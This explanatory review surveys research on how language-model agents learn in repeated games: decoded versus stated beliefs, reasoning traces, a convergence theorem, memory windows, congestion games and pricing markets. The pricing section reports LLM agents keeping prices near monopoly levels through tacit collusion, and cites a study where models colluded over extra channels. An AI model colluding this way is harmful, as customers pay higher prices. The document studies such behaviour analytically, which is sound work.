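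In the matrix games, Llama's internal beliefs initially updated by about the right amount. Later updates were usually in the right direction but too small. The coefficient for internal beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in the poker and word games. The models' stated beliefs were less coherent than their internal ones in early rounds and also became less coherent over time.

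A player whose updates are too small can still make good choices. After two As, a Bayesian assigns probability 0.72 to another A, and the player with half-sized updates assigns 0.67. They choose differently only if the best response changes between those two probabilities.

### From belief to action

Sobotka and colleagues then calculated the best response to each decoded belief and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own choice probabilities. The best response would have earned more in about 95% of games. For Llama, it would have captured 96.2% of the gain available to a player who knew the opponent's true strategy.

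The 95% figure makes the models look worse than they were. With two actions, always choosing the better one beats any mixture, so even a model that chose it 99% of the time would count as improvable. The figure mainly shows how often the decoded belief pointed to the better action. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama covered 34.4% of the distance from random to optimal play, equivalent to choosing the better action about 67% of the time if every choice matters equally.

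Best responses to the models' stated beliefs also earned more than the models did, so the gap does not depend on the probe. The decoded belief may be little more than how often the opponent had played A, so a player who tracked that frequency and chose the action with the higher expected payoff would probably have earned clearly more than Llama.

The letters used for the actions explain part of the gap. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response to the decoded belief, but it gave B a much lower and more variable probability when B was the best response. Llama still preferred the letter A when the researchers listed B first. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently raise payoffs.

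To test whether the decoded beliefs influence choices, Sobotka and colleagues shifted the models' internal states in the direction that the probe associates with a different opponent. They then checked whether the models' choices moved towards the ones they make when actually playing that opponent. In the matrix games, this happened in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in the poker game, the rate was no better than chance.

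The models may hold an accurate belief and use it poorly, or their choices may depend on a richer internal representation that the probe only partly captures. Sobotka and colleagues count both as a gap between belief and action, because the accurate information was available in either case. The difference matters for fitting a learning model, because in the second case the agent may be responding sensibly to a belief that nobody has measured.

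Asking models for their beliefs leaves the same ambiguity. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, had three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play five card and board games, and asked for their beliefs in a separate call after each action. In situations where the models' actions responded to the state of the game, Qwen's actions matched the best response to its stated belief 19 percentage points more often than chance, and Mistral's did so 17 points more often. OLMo's did so 4 points less often than chance. Kingston and colleagues conclude only that the stated beliefs and actions are inconsistent, since the action may have followed a different, unstated belief.

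In one of Sobotka and colleagues' results, the models seem to choose well without good beliefs. The probes identified the opponent's type least accurately when the two types differed in their payoffs and the model had to work out each type's equilibrium strategy. Yet Llama chose a best response 94% of the time and Qwen 86%. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models acted directly on the record and the payoffs. A simpler explanation may be that the model's two actions had equal expected payoffs. In the example prompt in their appendix, a type 1 opponent in equilibrium plays A 50.5% of the time, which gives the model an expected payoff of about 6.4 points from either action. Against type 2, either action gives about 6.1 points. If opponents play such mixed equilibria, every choice is a best response.

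### Models that can reason before answering

The main prompt told the models to reply with only a single letter, so the results describe models that could not write out their reasoning before choosing.

The appendix adds GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, and GPT-5.4 mini, which did not. Their internal states are not public, so these tests use only stated beliefs. The two reasoning models usually stated more accurate beliefs and mostly did not show the bias towards one letter. Their updates still became less coherent, but more slowly.

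Sobotka and colleagues report the payoff comparison only for GPT-5.4 mini. A best response to its own stated beliefs would have raised the model's expected payoff in 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of games where it had three actions. The gap is small for this newer model in the simplest games, but its size in reasoning models is unknown.

Other evidence suggests that reasoning models are better at using beliefs than at forming them. In the hide-and-seek study by Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.4 nearly always chose the best action once it knew what the opponent believed, but it was poor at inferring that belief. Outside games, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models deciding which contracts to accept acted roughly rationally given their own estimates of success. That test was lenient, because it counted decisions as rational if they fitted any preference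 for more wealth over less.

### Beliefs inside a reasoning trace

When a model reasons in writing, researchers can follow its belief from sentence to sentence. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026), a study led by Chaipat Tirapongprasert, did this for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The model played 250 prisoner's dilemmas of 30 rounds each, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and gave the chance of another round as 70%. After each sentence of reasoning, the researchers interrupted a copy of the model and asked which of five strategies the opponent was following and whether to cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer.

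In round 14 of one game against an opponent that always cooperated, the model reread the record several times before it correctly identified the opponent's strategy. Within about five more sentences, its probability of defecting rose sharply and stayed high. The pattern held across games. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, the average probability the model gave to the opponent's true strategy rose from 0.65 to 1.0, and its probability of defecting rose from 0.60 to 0.98.

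| Opponent | Opponent identified, before reasoning | After reasoning | Probability of the best action, before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 0.71 | 0.35 |

A model that always defected would score well in the first four rows whatever it believed about its opponent, because defection is the best action against the first three opponents and against grim trigger once the model has provoked it. Tit-for-tat is the better test because the best response is to cooperate. In those games, the model tended to cooperate when it had identified the opponent and to defect when it had not.

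The timing also suggests that beliefs guide actions. Against the unconditional cooperator, the model's belief typically settled 40% of the way through the reasoning, while its action settled only at the end. For all five opponents, changes in belief predicted later changes in action better than changes in action predicted later changes in belief. This is a correlation, and an answer forced partway through the reasoning shows what the model would have said at that point, which may not be what drove its final choice.

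The mistakes against tit-for-tat reinforced themselves. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model settled on the wrong opponent, it had identified the right one earlier in its reasoning and then changed its mind. After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks the same as an opponent that always defects. A model that believes it faces constant defection will defect, and tit-for-tat then defects in return, which fits the same belief. With a 70% chance of another round, defecting for good earns 1 point a round, for an expected total of 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Cooperating from now on against tit-for-tat earns 0 in the first round and 3 in each later round, for an expected total of 0.7 × 3/0.3 = 7.

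### A theorem about agents that learn and respond well

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, March 2026) proves that agents eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and eventually respond almost optimally to those beliefs.

The theorem extends a result by Kalai and Lehrer from 1993, in which players always choose exact best responses. Nachbar later showed that players often cannot both predict correctly and respond optimally after every possible history. Norman responded in 2022 by requiring this only along the realised path, the history that actually occurs. Kang adopts this and also allows agents to respond badly for a while, provided they eventually stop doing so.

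More precisely, for any small margin ε, the agents will with probability one reach a round after which their future play is within ε of the play of some approximate equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by deviating. The measure of closeness gives less weight to differences in distant rounds.

The main version assumes an infinitely repeated game with known payoffs and visible actions. Each agent's initial beliefs must contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give positive probability to every event that can actually happen. The opponent may also be learning, because a learning rule is a fixed plan that assigns a choice to every history.

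The theorem also requires a stage game in which at least one player has an action it could announce in advance without getting less than its minmax payoff, the most it can secure against an opponent trying to minimise its payoff. Defection meets this condition in the prisoner's dilemma. In Matching Pennies, a player who announces heads always loses, but could win half the time by randomising. The theorem therefore does not apply to Matching Pennies or rock-paper-scissors.

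Kang argues that language models behave less like exact optimisers than like players who draw one hypothesis about the opponent at random, according to their beliefs, and respond best to it. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, such a player loses at most the probability that two independent draws would differ:

loss ≤ 1 − Σ p²

where p is the belief in each hypothesis. With beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2 the bound is 0.32, and with 0.99 and 0.01 it is about 0.02. The guarantee therefore needs beliefs to concentrate, at least on hypotheses that call for the same response.

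The decline in coherence matters because play might still converge, but far too late to be useful. Against type 1 in the earlier example, a perfect Bayesian's log odds grow by 0.8 ln 2 − 0.2 ln 3 ≈ 0.33 a round on average, so the player reaches 99% certainty in about 14 rounds. If the update in round t were only 1/t of the correct size, reaching the same certainty would take about half a million rounds.

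The experiments last at most 30 rounds, so they cannot refute a claim about what happens eventually, but they do give reasons to doubt that current agents meet its assumptions. Belief updates became less coherent over time in every model that Sobotka and colleagues tested this way, including the reasoning models. Llama responded poorly even to beliefs it could state. GPT-5.4 responded well to true beliefs but had trouble forming them.

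Kang's own experiments do not answer this question. Copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played five games, including the prisoner's dilemma, for at least 200 rounds. When the prompt described a cooperative equilibrium and encouraged the agents to expect it from each other, agents using Kang's procedure followed it in at least 99.5% of the late rounds. Agents that chose directly, or predicted only the next move, never did. But in Kang's procedure, the language model only names the opponent's strategy from a list, and a program then simulates the possible replies and selects the best one. The program therefore supplies the link between belief and action that Sobotka and colleagues found to be weak.

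Reaching an equilibrium also does not guarantee a good result. Permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and an agent that mistakes tit-for-tat for constant defection can settle into it while correctly predicting each of its opponent's moves.

### What a missing link does to a fitted model

Three players might each choose the better of two actions in two thirds of rounds, but for different reasons. The table shows how each would play if an experimenter told them the truth about the opponent or doubled every payoff.

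| Player | Normal play | True belief supplied | Payoffs doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the opponent, but acts on it in a third of rounds and otherwise tosses a coin | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Knows the opponent and follows the logit choice rule | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Is wrong about the opponent in a third of rounds and always responds best to its belief | 67% | 100% | 67% |

Suppose the better action is worth 2 points more in every round. Fitting a belief-learning model that tracks the opponent correctly will give the same λ for all three players, because odds of two to one require 2λ = ln 2, or λ ≈ 0.35. This estimate suggests noisy choice, but only the second player chooses noisily. A low λ can therefore also come from a player that rarely uses its accurate belief or one that follows a false belief exactly.

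GPT-5.4 resembles the third player, since giving it the true belief removed most of its mistakes. Llama does not, because writing its decoded beliefs into the prompt changed its choices considerably without reliably improving its payoffs.

In EWA, the missing link can also distort δ, the weight on forgone payoffs. A preference for the letter A or for the option listed first looks like reinforcement and pulls δ towards zero unless the fitted model has a constant for that preference. The agent then appears to ignore what it could have earned, even if its internal states contain that information.

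If belief updates shrink too much over time, early rounds count for more than recent ones, and φ, the weight on old evidence, would have to be above 1 to capture this. A fit that limits φ to the usual range will stop at 1 and suggest perfect memory. The opponent's first and latest moves were also the easiest to recover from Llama's internal states. If Llama gives those moves extra weight when choosing, no single value of φ can describe that pattern.

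Researchers can avoid some of these errors by using measured beliefs in the choice rule instead of beliefs calculated from past play:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c − λ · G))

Here G is the expected advantage of A given the belief that the agent states or the probe decodes, and c is the agent's preference for the letter A itself. If λ is high, the agent's choices follow the measured belief, whether or not that belief is true. Comparing the belief with the opponent's real strategy then shows how well the agent has learnt. If λ is low, either the agent responds poorly to its belief or the measured belief is not the one it acts on.

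## Convention, dilemma and routing games: what agents are shown of the past

People forget earlier rounds, and EWA's decay parameter φ measures how quickly old evidence loses its influence. Earlier rounds can usually affect a language model's choice only through the text in its prompt. If the experimenter includes only the last ten rounds, the agent cannot respond to anything earlier, so a low fitted φ may reflect that cutoff rather than how the agent weights past evidence.

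Suppose an agent gives equal weight to the last M rounds and no weight to earlier ones. Counting the latest round as zero, the evidence it uses is on average (M − 1)/2 rounds old. In weighted fictitious play the average age is φ/(1 − φ). Setting the two equal gives

φ ≈ (M − 1) / (M + 1)

or 0.33 for a window of two rounds, 0.67 for five and 0.82 for ten. The last figure falls in the range that Camerer and Ho estimated for people, yet this agent forgets nothing that it can see. Ten rounds is also the window that Sohail and colleagues gave their agents.

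Researchers can separate the window from the agent's own forgetting by discounting only the rounds in the prompt:

b(i) = Σₖ φᵏ · I(i, k) / Σₖ φᵏ, for k = 0, …, M − 1

Here b(i) is the predicted probability of action i, and I(i, k) equals 1 if the opponent chose i in the round k places before the latest one. If φ is 1, the agent weighs everything it sees equally. An estimate that stays the same when the experimenter changes M probably describes the agent.

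### Agreeing on a letter

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) varied how many past interactions agents saw while keeping the game the same. They placed sixteen copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on a network in which each agent had three neighbours. In every round, two neighbours drawn at random each picked one of ten letters. Each earned 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt showed an agent its last 2, 5 or 10 interactions, with both letters and the result.

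Four of the eight networks were decentralised, with short paths between agents. The other four, which the researchers call centralised, had longer paths and mostly tighter clusters. Each combination of network and window had 18 runs of 1,600 rounds.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert fitted two rules to the choices. Under fictitious play, a letter is worth 100 · b − 50 · (1 − b), where b is the share of remembered partners who chose it. Under reinforcement, it is worth the average payoff the agent earned from it within the window, or 0 if the agent has not tried it. If an agent with a window of five has always chosen C while its partners chose D, C, D, C and D, both rules give C a value of 10. Fictitious play gives D a value of 40 and so favours D, whereas reinforcement gives D a value of 0 and so favours C.

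| Letter | Value under fictitious play | Value under reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 10 |
| D | 40 | 0 |
| Any other | −50 | 0 |

The fictitious player switches to D. The reinforcement learner stays with C because it has never earned anything from D.

Fictitious play assigned higher probabilities than reinforcement to the agents' choices at all three window lengths, and its advantage was largest with a window of two interactions. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert counted only whether the chosen letter was among a rule's top-rated ones, the two rules did about equally well after the early rounds. The two measures differ partly because of ties. If an agent remembers failing with M against Y and with P against J, fictitious play rates Y and J highest, while reinforcement rates all eight untried letters equally. A choice of J counts as correct for both rules, but fictitious play gives it a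 probability of up to one half and reinforcement only about one eighth.

This is reasonable evidence that Gemini used its partners' letters, but the design made that result more likely. The agents' instructions were to decide which letter was most likely to succeed, which is close to telling them to follow fictitious play. Both rules also weighted the whole window equally, so the fit does not show whether Gemini gave more weight to recent interactions. Given 240 of the same histories, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini chose the same letter as Gemini 95.4% and 94.2% of the time, respectively.

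The window had a large effect on the groups. In the table, a group counts as settled once the number of letters in use stays close to its final value, which may be more than one letter.

| Interactions shown | Decentralised: matches in last 50 rounds | Rounds to settle | Centralised: matches in last 50 rounds | Rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 419 | 94.2% | 926 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 482 | 90.6% | 284 |
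| 10 | 85.2% | 615 | 89.1% | 190 |

When all its partners change from D to C, an agent using fictitious play needs two interactions to follow them with a window of two, but six with a window of ten. Each agent plays in about one round in eight, so this takes roughly 16 rounds with the shorter window and 48 with the longer one. In centralised networks, longer windows made groups settle sooner but left more competing letters, because clusters held on to their local choices.

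### Longer histories and less cooperation

Evidence from old rounds does more harm when players can hold it against each other. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open-weight models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with three runs per setting. In the prompt, the researchers showed the agents between 0 and 80 earlier rounds, told them there was a 99% chance of another round and asked them to reason before choosing.

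Two of the games were the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game with three players. In the traveller's dilemma, two players claim between 2 and 5 points, and the lower claimant takes 2 points from the other. Cooperating means claiming 5. The trust game in this study resembles a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs for the two roles. Each player gets 10 for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection.

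| Model and game | 2 rounds shown | 5 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 36.2% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 92.7% | 98.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trust game | 50.8% | 47.0% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveller's dilemma | 88.9% | 50.2% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
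| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game | 98.0% | 92.0% | 90.2% | 98.3% |

Liu and colleagues classify 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game as immune to longer histories. Llama 3.3 and Qwen were immune in three games each and Llama 4 Scout in two, while Gemma 3 12B and GPT-OSS-120B were immune only in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral 7B were immune in none. Not all of the other 18 combinations show a collapse, since Mistral's cooperation in the trust game fell only from 37.8% with two rounds of history to 34.8% with eighty.

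A longer record can reduce cooperation even if the agent's strategy stays the same. Suppose both players cooperate only when the visible record contains no defection, and each defects by mistake in 1% of rounds. Counting only these mistakes and not the retaliation they cause, a two-round record is free of defection with probability 0.99⁴, or 96%, and an eighty-round record with probability 0.99¹⁶⁰, or 20%. Such an agent may appear to play a forgiving strategy with a short record and grim trigger with a long one, so a strategy share estimated from its play also depends on how many rounds it is shown.

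Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the record's content separately from that of its length. In the trust game, they kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented mutual cooperation. Llama 3.3's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, Gemma's from 9.5% to 84.0% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 3.4% to 36.3%. Length alone therefore cannot explain the decline. Hiding old defections doesn't explain all of Gemma's increase either, since it cooperated only 51.2% of the time when the prompt contained only two real rounds.

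Reasoning often made the decline worse. With 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 cooperated in every round of the trust game when it had to answer without reasoning. Across the 28 combinations, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, the same in 7 and lower in 4. However, Gemma contributed 53% of the time in the public goods game with reasoning and never without it. When GPT-OSS-120B saw ten rounds of the trust game, it cooperated 57.6% of the time with reasoning and 22.2% without it.

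The data from runs without reasoning may contain an error. Mistral contributed at least 99.9% of the time in the public goods game with one, two or five rounds visible, but 74.7% with three, close to its 71.0% with reasoning. Several other models show similar jumps at three rounds, as if those runs had used the reasoning prompt.

To test whether the style of reasoning matters, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral on reasoning from the public goods game that considered future benefits. With 80 past rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game and from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game. But 98% of the reasoning selected for training ended in cooperation, so Mistral may have learnt to cooperate unconditionally, which would produce the same rates when copies of one model play each other.

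### When operators choose the memory

Operators may have a reason to choose long memories even when short ones are better for the group. Liu and colleagues also mixed agents that saw 2 rounds with agents that saw 80. In the public goods game, each player starts with one point, and a contributed point pays half a point to each of the three players. A player's average payoff is therefore

1 − own contribution rate + 0.5 × sum of all three contribution rates

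When one GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short memory played two with long memories, it contributed 37.7% of the time and they contributed 5.0%. The table shows the formula's results for these rates and those in the other groups. Entries are ranges where Liu and colleagues report different rates for the same setting. The top right entry is based on the assumption that a lone agent with a long memory also contributes 5% of the time.

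| Memory of the other two agents | Own agent sees 2 rounds | Own agent sees 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 1.22–1.24 | 1.37 |
| 80 rounds | 0.86 | 1.03–1.11 |

On these figures, each operator earns more by choosing the long memory, whatever the others choose, but if all three choose it, they earn less than if all had chosen the short one. The choice of memory is then itself a social dilemma. With Mistral, the lone agent with a short memory also earned less than it would have in a group with only long memories. With Llama 4 Scout it earned more, so the dilemma does not hold for every model.

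### Payoffs, regrets and traffic

The record can also omit forgone payoffs or other players' choices. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), 18 GPT-4o agents chose routes through a road network for 40 rounds. The first network has two routes, and each agent loses 210 points plus 10 for every agent on its route, including itself. In equilibrium, nine agents take each route and everyone loses 300 points.

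The second network adds a bridge that joins the congested halves of the two routes and avoids both fixed charges. Switching to the bridge route saves a driver at least 30 points whatever the others do, so in equilibrium all 18 drivers take it and each is charged 360 points. This is Braess's paradox, in which an extra road leaves every driver worse off.

Some prompts showed past payoffs and others showed regrets. An agent's regret in a round is the best payoff it could have earned, given what the others did, minus the payoff it earned. Suppose 13 drivers take one route in the first network and 5 take the other. A driver on the busier route pays 340. If it had switched, it would have been the sixth driver on the other route and paid 270, so its regret is 70.

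The prompts also differed in whether they listed everyone's choices or only the agent's own, and in whether they gave a summary or the full chat, including the agent's earlier answers. The table shows the average number of agents on the bridge route; the equilibrium number is 18.

| Information about past rounds | Full chat | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
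| Payoffs and own choices | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regrets and everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regrets and own choices | 17.5 | 17.7 |

Under EWA, a player who sees only its own payoffs has to work out what other actions would have earned. A prompt that lists regrets provides some of this information, so it could raise the fitted δ, the weight on forgone payoffs, even if the language model stays the same.

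The layout of the history can also change how much of the past agents seem to use. In the first network, about 40% of the agents took the less crowded route when shown summaries, but only about 15% did so when shown full chats, because many agents tended to switch together. Goodyear and colleagues read some of the agents' reasoning and found that those shown full chats often considered only the last round. A fitted φ could then be close to zero even though the prompt contained the whole history.

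On the second network, drivers were worse off when they were closer to equilibrium. With the average number of drivers on each route, agents shown summaries of payoffs and everyone's choices would have paid about 315 each, while those shown summaries of their own regrets would have paid about 357. Regret compares routes while holding the other drivers' choices fixed, so agents can't learn from it that everyone would pay less if they all avoided the bridge.

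### Two learning algorithms for comparison

Goodyear and colleagues compared GPT-4o with two standard algorithms designed to keep average regret low over time. Multiplicative weights gives every route a weight w and updates all the weights after each round according to the loss ℓ, the rescaled cost of each route:

wᵢ ← wᵢ · exp(−η · ℓᵢ)

The learning rule chooses each route with probability proportional to its weight, and the learning rate η determines how quickly the weights change. This is equivalent to EWA with full weight on forgone payoffs (δ = 1), no forgetting (φ = 1), attractions that add up over time (ρ = 0) and λ = η.

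EXP3 learns only from the route it took, as a reinforcement learner does. With k routes, it chooses route i with probability

pᵢ = (1 − γ) · wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ + γ/k

where γ is the share of choices it makes purely to explore. It divides the observed loss by pᵢ before updating the weight. A route with a 20% chance of selection has its loss multiplied by five, which compensates for the rounds in which the algorithm does not try it.

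Over the 40 rounds on the second network, an average of 13.9 of the 18 drivers took the bridge route under multiplicative weights, and 13.8 did under EXP3. In an earlier experiment by Rapoport and co-authors with 18 people, the average was 14.8. GPT-4o agents shown summaries of their own regrets were closer to equilibrium than any of these, with an average of 17.7.

That does not show that GPT-4o learns better than the algorithms, because its prompt contained the cost formulas and it could work out the best route before the first round, while the algorithms started with equal weights. The EXP3 result also conflicts with the stated settings. With γ = 0.75 and three routes, each of the other two routes has a probability of at least 0.25, so the bridge route cannot average more than 9 drivers. The formula in the appendix misplaces the exploration term, and the simulation may contain the same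 error.

Later models can also all make the same choice when they see the same record. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari's *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of 16 GPT-6 Luna agents each had one job per agent to submit to server A, which handled six jobs a round, or server B, which handled two. When the prompt showed the previous round's request counts, the same pattern occurred in all 12 groups: all 16 agents chose A, the ten that A rejected all moved to B, and the remaining eight all returned to A. Jobs finished sooner when the researchers hid the counts.

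Hiding the counts did harm when A had recovered from a failure but a delayed status report still listed it as down. With one version of the prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 20% of deadlines with the counts and 74% without them, because agents could tell from the counts that A was working again. In a later test, Ezaki and colleagues gave the agents numbers without explaining what to do with them. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents spread out more and completed more jobs when the numbers differed within a group than when everyone had the same number.

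### Separate agents or one for everyone

A group can also fail because its members have different information. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single coordinator serving every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios involving a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic calendar, and group orders or bookings.

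Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four environments, though not for every model under every condition. With the shared budget, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value as coordinator, 30% as a team that could exchange messages and 7% as a team that could not. Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 32%, 12% and 2% in the same three conditions.

A coordinator sees every request in one context, but it also has authority over all the work and no rival agents, so these gaps do not measure the effect of information alone. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams often failed to act on facts they had. In 80% of the cases where they missed an urgent patient whose details had arrived over several calls, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Instructions to book such patients the same day and act on information from other callers raised the Opus 5 team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the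 coordinator's 84.3%.

Missing information mattered more in the group orders and bookings, where one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of completed team episodes, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in context when ordering in only 47% to 67%. Agents that had the request in context honoured it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for those that did not. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed episodes with and without a block on checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of reruns with the block and 46% of those without it. A learning model fitted to the message log would treat many of these agents as having ignored a request they had not yet seen.

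## Pricing games: telling collusion from high prices

In most of the games so far, cooperation helped the players and harmed nobody else, but when sellers cooperate on price, their customers pay more.

In a repeated pricing game, each seller sets a price every round, sees the other prices and its own profit, and then sets a price again. Most experiments with language models use a market that Calvano and co-authors designed in 2020 for simpler algorithms. Each unit costs 1 to produce. Customers favour the cheaper product, but some stay with the dearer one and some buy nothing. If two sellers charge p₁ and p₂, seller 1's share of customers is

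q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where the final 1 represents buying nothing. The competitive price, the Nash equilibrium of a single round, is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' combined profit, is about 1.92. With 100 potential customers, each seller earns 22.29 a round at the competitive price and 33.75 at the monopoly price. Researchers report results on a scale between the two benchmarks:

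index = (observed − competitive) / (monopoly − competitive)

The index can use prices or profits. The two versions move in opposite directions when prices rise above the monopoly level, because sellers then lose so many customers that profits fall.

### When undercutting does not pay

Sellers collude tacitly when they keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement because undercutting would bring punishment later. Suppose two sellers earn 10 each per round at the monopoly price. One that undercuts earns 15 in that round, and 6 in every later round because its rival retaliates for good. If a unit of profit next round is worth d today, where d is the discount factor, undercutting does not pay when

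10/(1 − d) ≥ 15 + 6d/(1 − d)

Multiplying by 1 − d gives 10 ≥ 15 − 9d, so d must be at least 5/9.

Whether retaliation deters a price cut also depends on how long it lasts. If the rival retaliates for only one round, the cut gains 5 and costs at most 4, so it is profitable at any discount factor d. Two rounds of retaliation deter it only if d is at least 0.72. In the market of Calvano and co-authors, the most profitable undercutting price against a rival at the monopoly price is about 1.66, which earns 41.17. A permanent return to competitive prices would deter this undercutting if d is at least 0.39.

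All of these conditions concern what would happen after a price cut. If no seller cuts its price, the data contain only high prices, which many rules could have produced. A seller may keep its price high because it expects retaliation for a cut, or it may repeat a price that has been profitable, copy its rival, or always charge twice its cost.

### Two prompts, two price levels

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents play this game for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not give it the demand formula or mention that its rival was an AI. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds and wrote plans and insights for its next decision.

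One version of the instructions repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability, while the other encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Over the last 50 rounds, prices were above the competitive level in 21 runs with each version. The profitability version led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. The undercutting version led to an average price of 1.69. Agents with the profitability version knew that a lower price would sell more even without the hint, since they gave that answer 20 times out of 20 when asked directly.

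The August 2026 version of the paper adds runs with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. With the profitability version, its average price was 1.79 and its average profit 27.19, so GPT-4 is not the only model that sets high prices. In another new experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 agents with the undercutting version that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Collusion is harder to sustain among impatient sellers, yet the average price stayed at 1.69. This is only weak evidence against deterrence, because the researchers did not specify how impatient the agents should be, and any discount factor above 0.39 would be enough to sustain collusion.

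The agents in these experiments could communicate only through prices. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

### Why following a rival's price is weak evidence

To look for punishment, Fish and colleagues regressed each agent's price on its own previous price and its rival's previous price, r:

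p(t) = constant + g · p(t − 1) + h · r(t − 1)

A positive h means that an agent tends to charge less after its rival has charged less. They estimated h at 0.103 with the profitability version of the prompt and 0.022 with the undercutting version. They consider this consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme that was stronger where prices were higher.

But a seller that never punishes would also produce a positive h. If its rival cuts from 1.81 to 1.63, the price that maximises its profit in the current round falls from about 1.62 to 1.54. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that such a seller lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit its rival cuts, well above the 0.103 estimated for GPT-4. They also told gpt-oss-20b to consider only the current round, which gave it no reason to punish, and the regression still produced an h of 0.21. An agent that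 copies its rival's last price would have an h of 1.

In a later study, too, a larger h did not accompany higher prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices were again higher with the profitability version, but h was lower, at 0.077 compared with 0.165 for the other version. Researchers also cannot estimate h if prices never move, just as they cannot identify a learning rule from a record of constant defection.

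Fish and colleagues also returned finished games to an early round, deleted the agent's insights and replaced its plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. In 3,024 such trials, the next price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original game. When the replacement sentence was about undercutting, the next price was 0.038 lower on average. The researchers deleted the insights in both cases, so the deletion alone cannot explain why the prices moved in opposite directions.

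The plans therefore influence prices, although the shifts are less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. But the plans do not show that either agent would retaliate. Two agents can keep prices high because each wants to avoid a price war, even if neither would ever start one.

### Forcing a price cut

Tran and Yu test for retaliation by copying a market partway through a game. In the copy, they force one agent to cut its price by 10% for one round, then compare the rival's next prices with those in the original. Both versions use the same random seeds so that, as far as possible, any difference comes from the forced cut. To count as punishment, the rival's own cut must be larger than the one that would maximise its current profit, and the forced cut must not be profitable for the agent that made it.

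The researchers applied the test to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open-weight model, after training it with the engineers' form of reinforcement learning. In each run, it trained against a copy of itself, a rival playing tit-for-tat, or a cheater. The cheater undercuts the monopoly price by 10% to 25% in about half of all rounds, and only a costly price war makes it stop for a while. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The table shows the first run of each kind. A response of 1 means the rival matched the whole price cut.

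| Trained against | Price index | Response to a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.12 | 0.00 |
| A copy of itself | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| A cheater | 1.16 | 1.00 |

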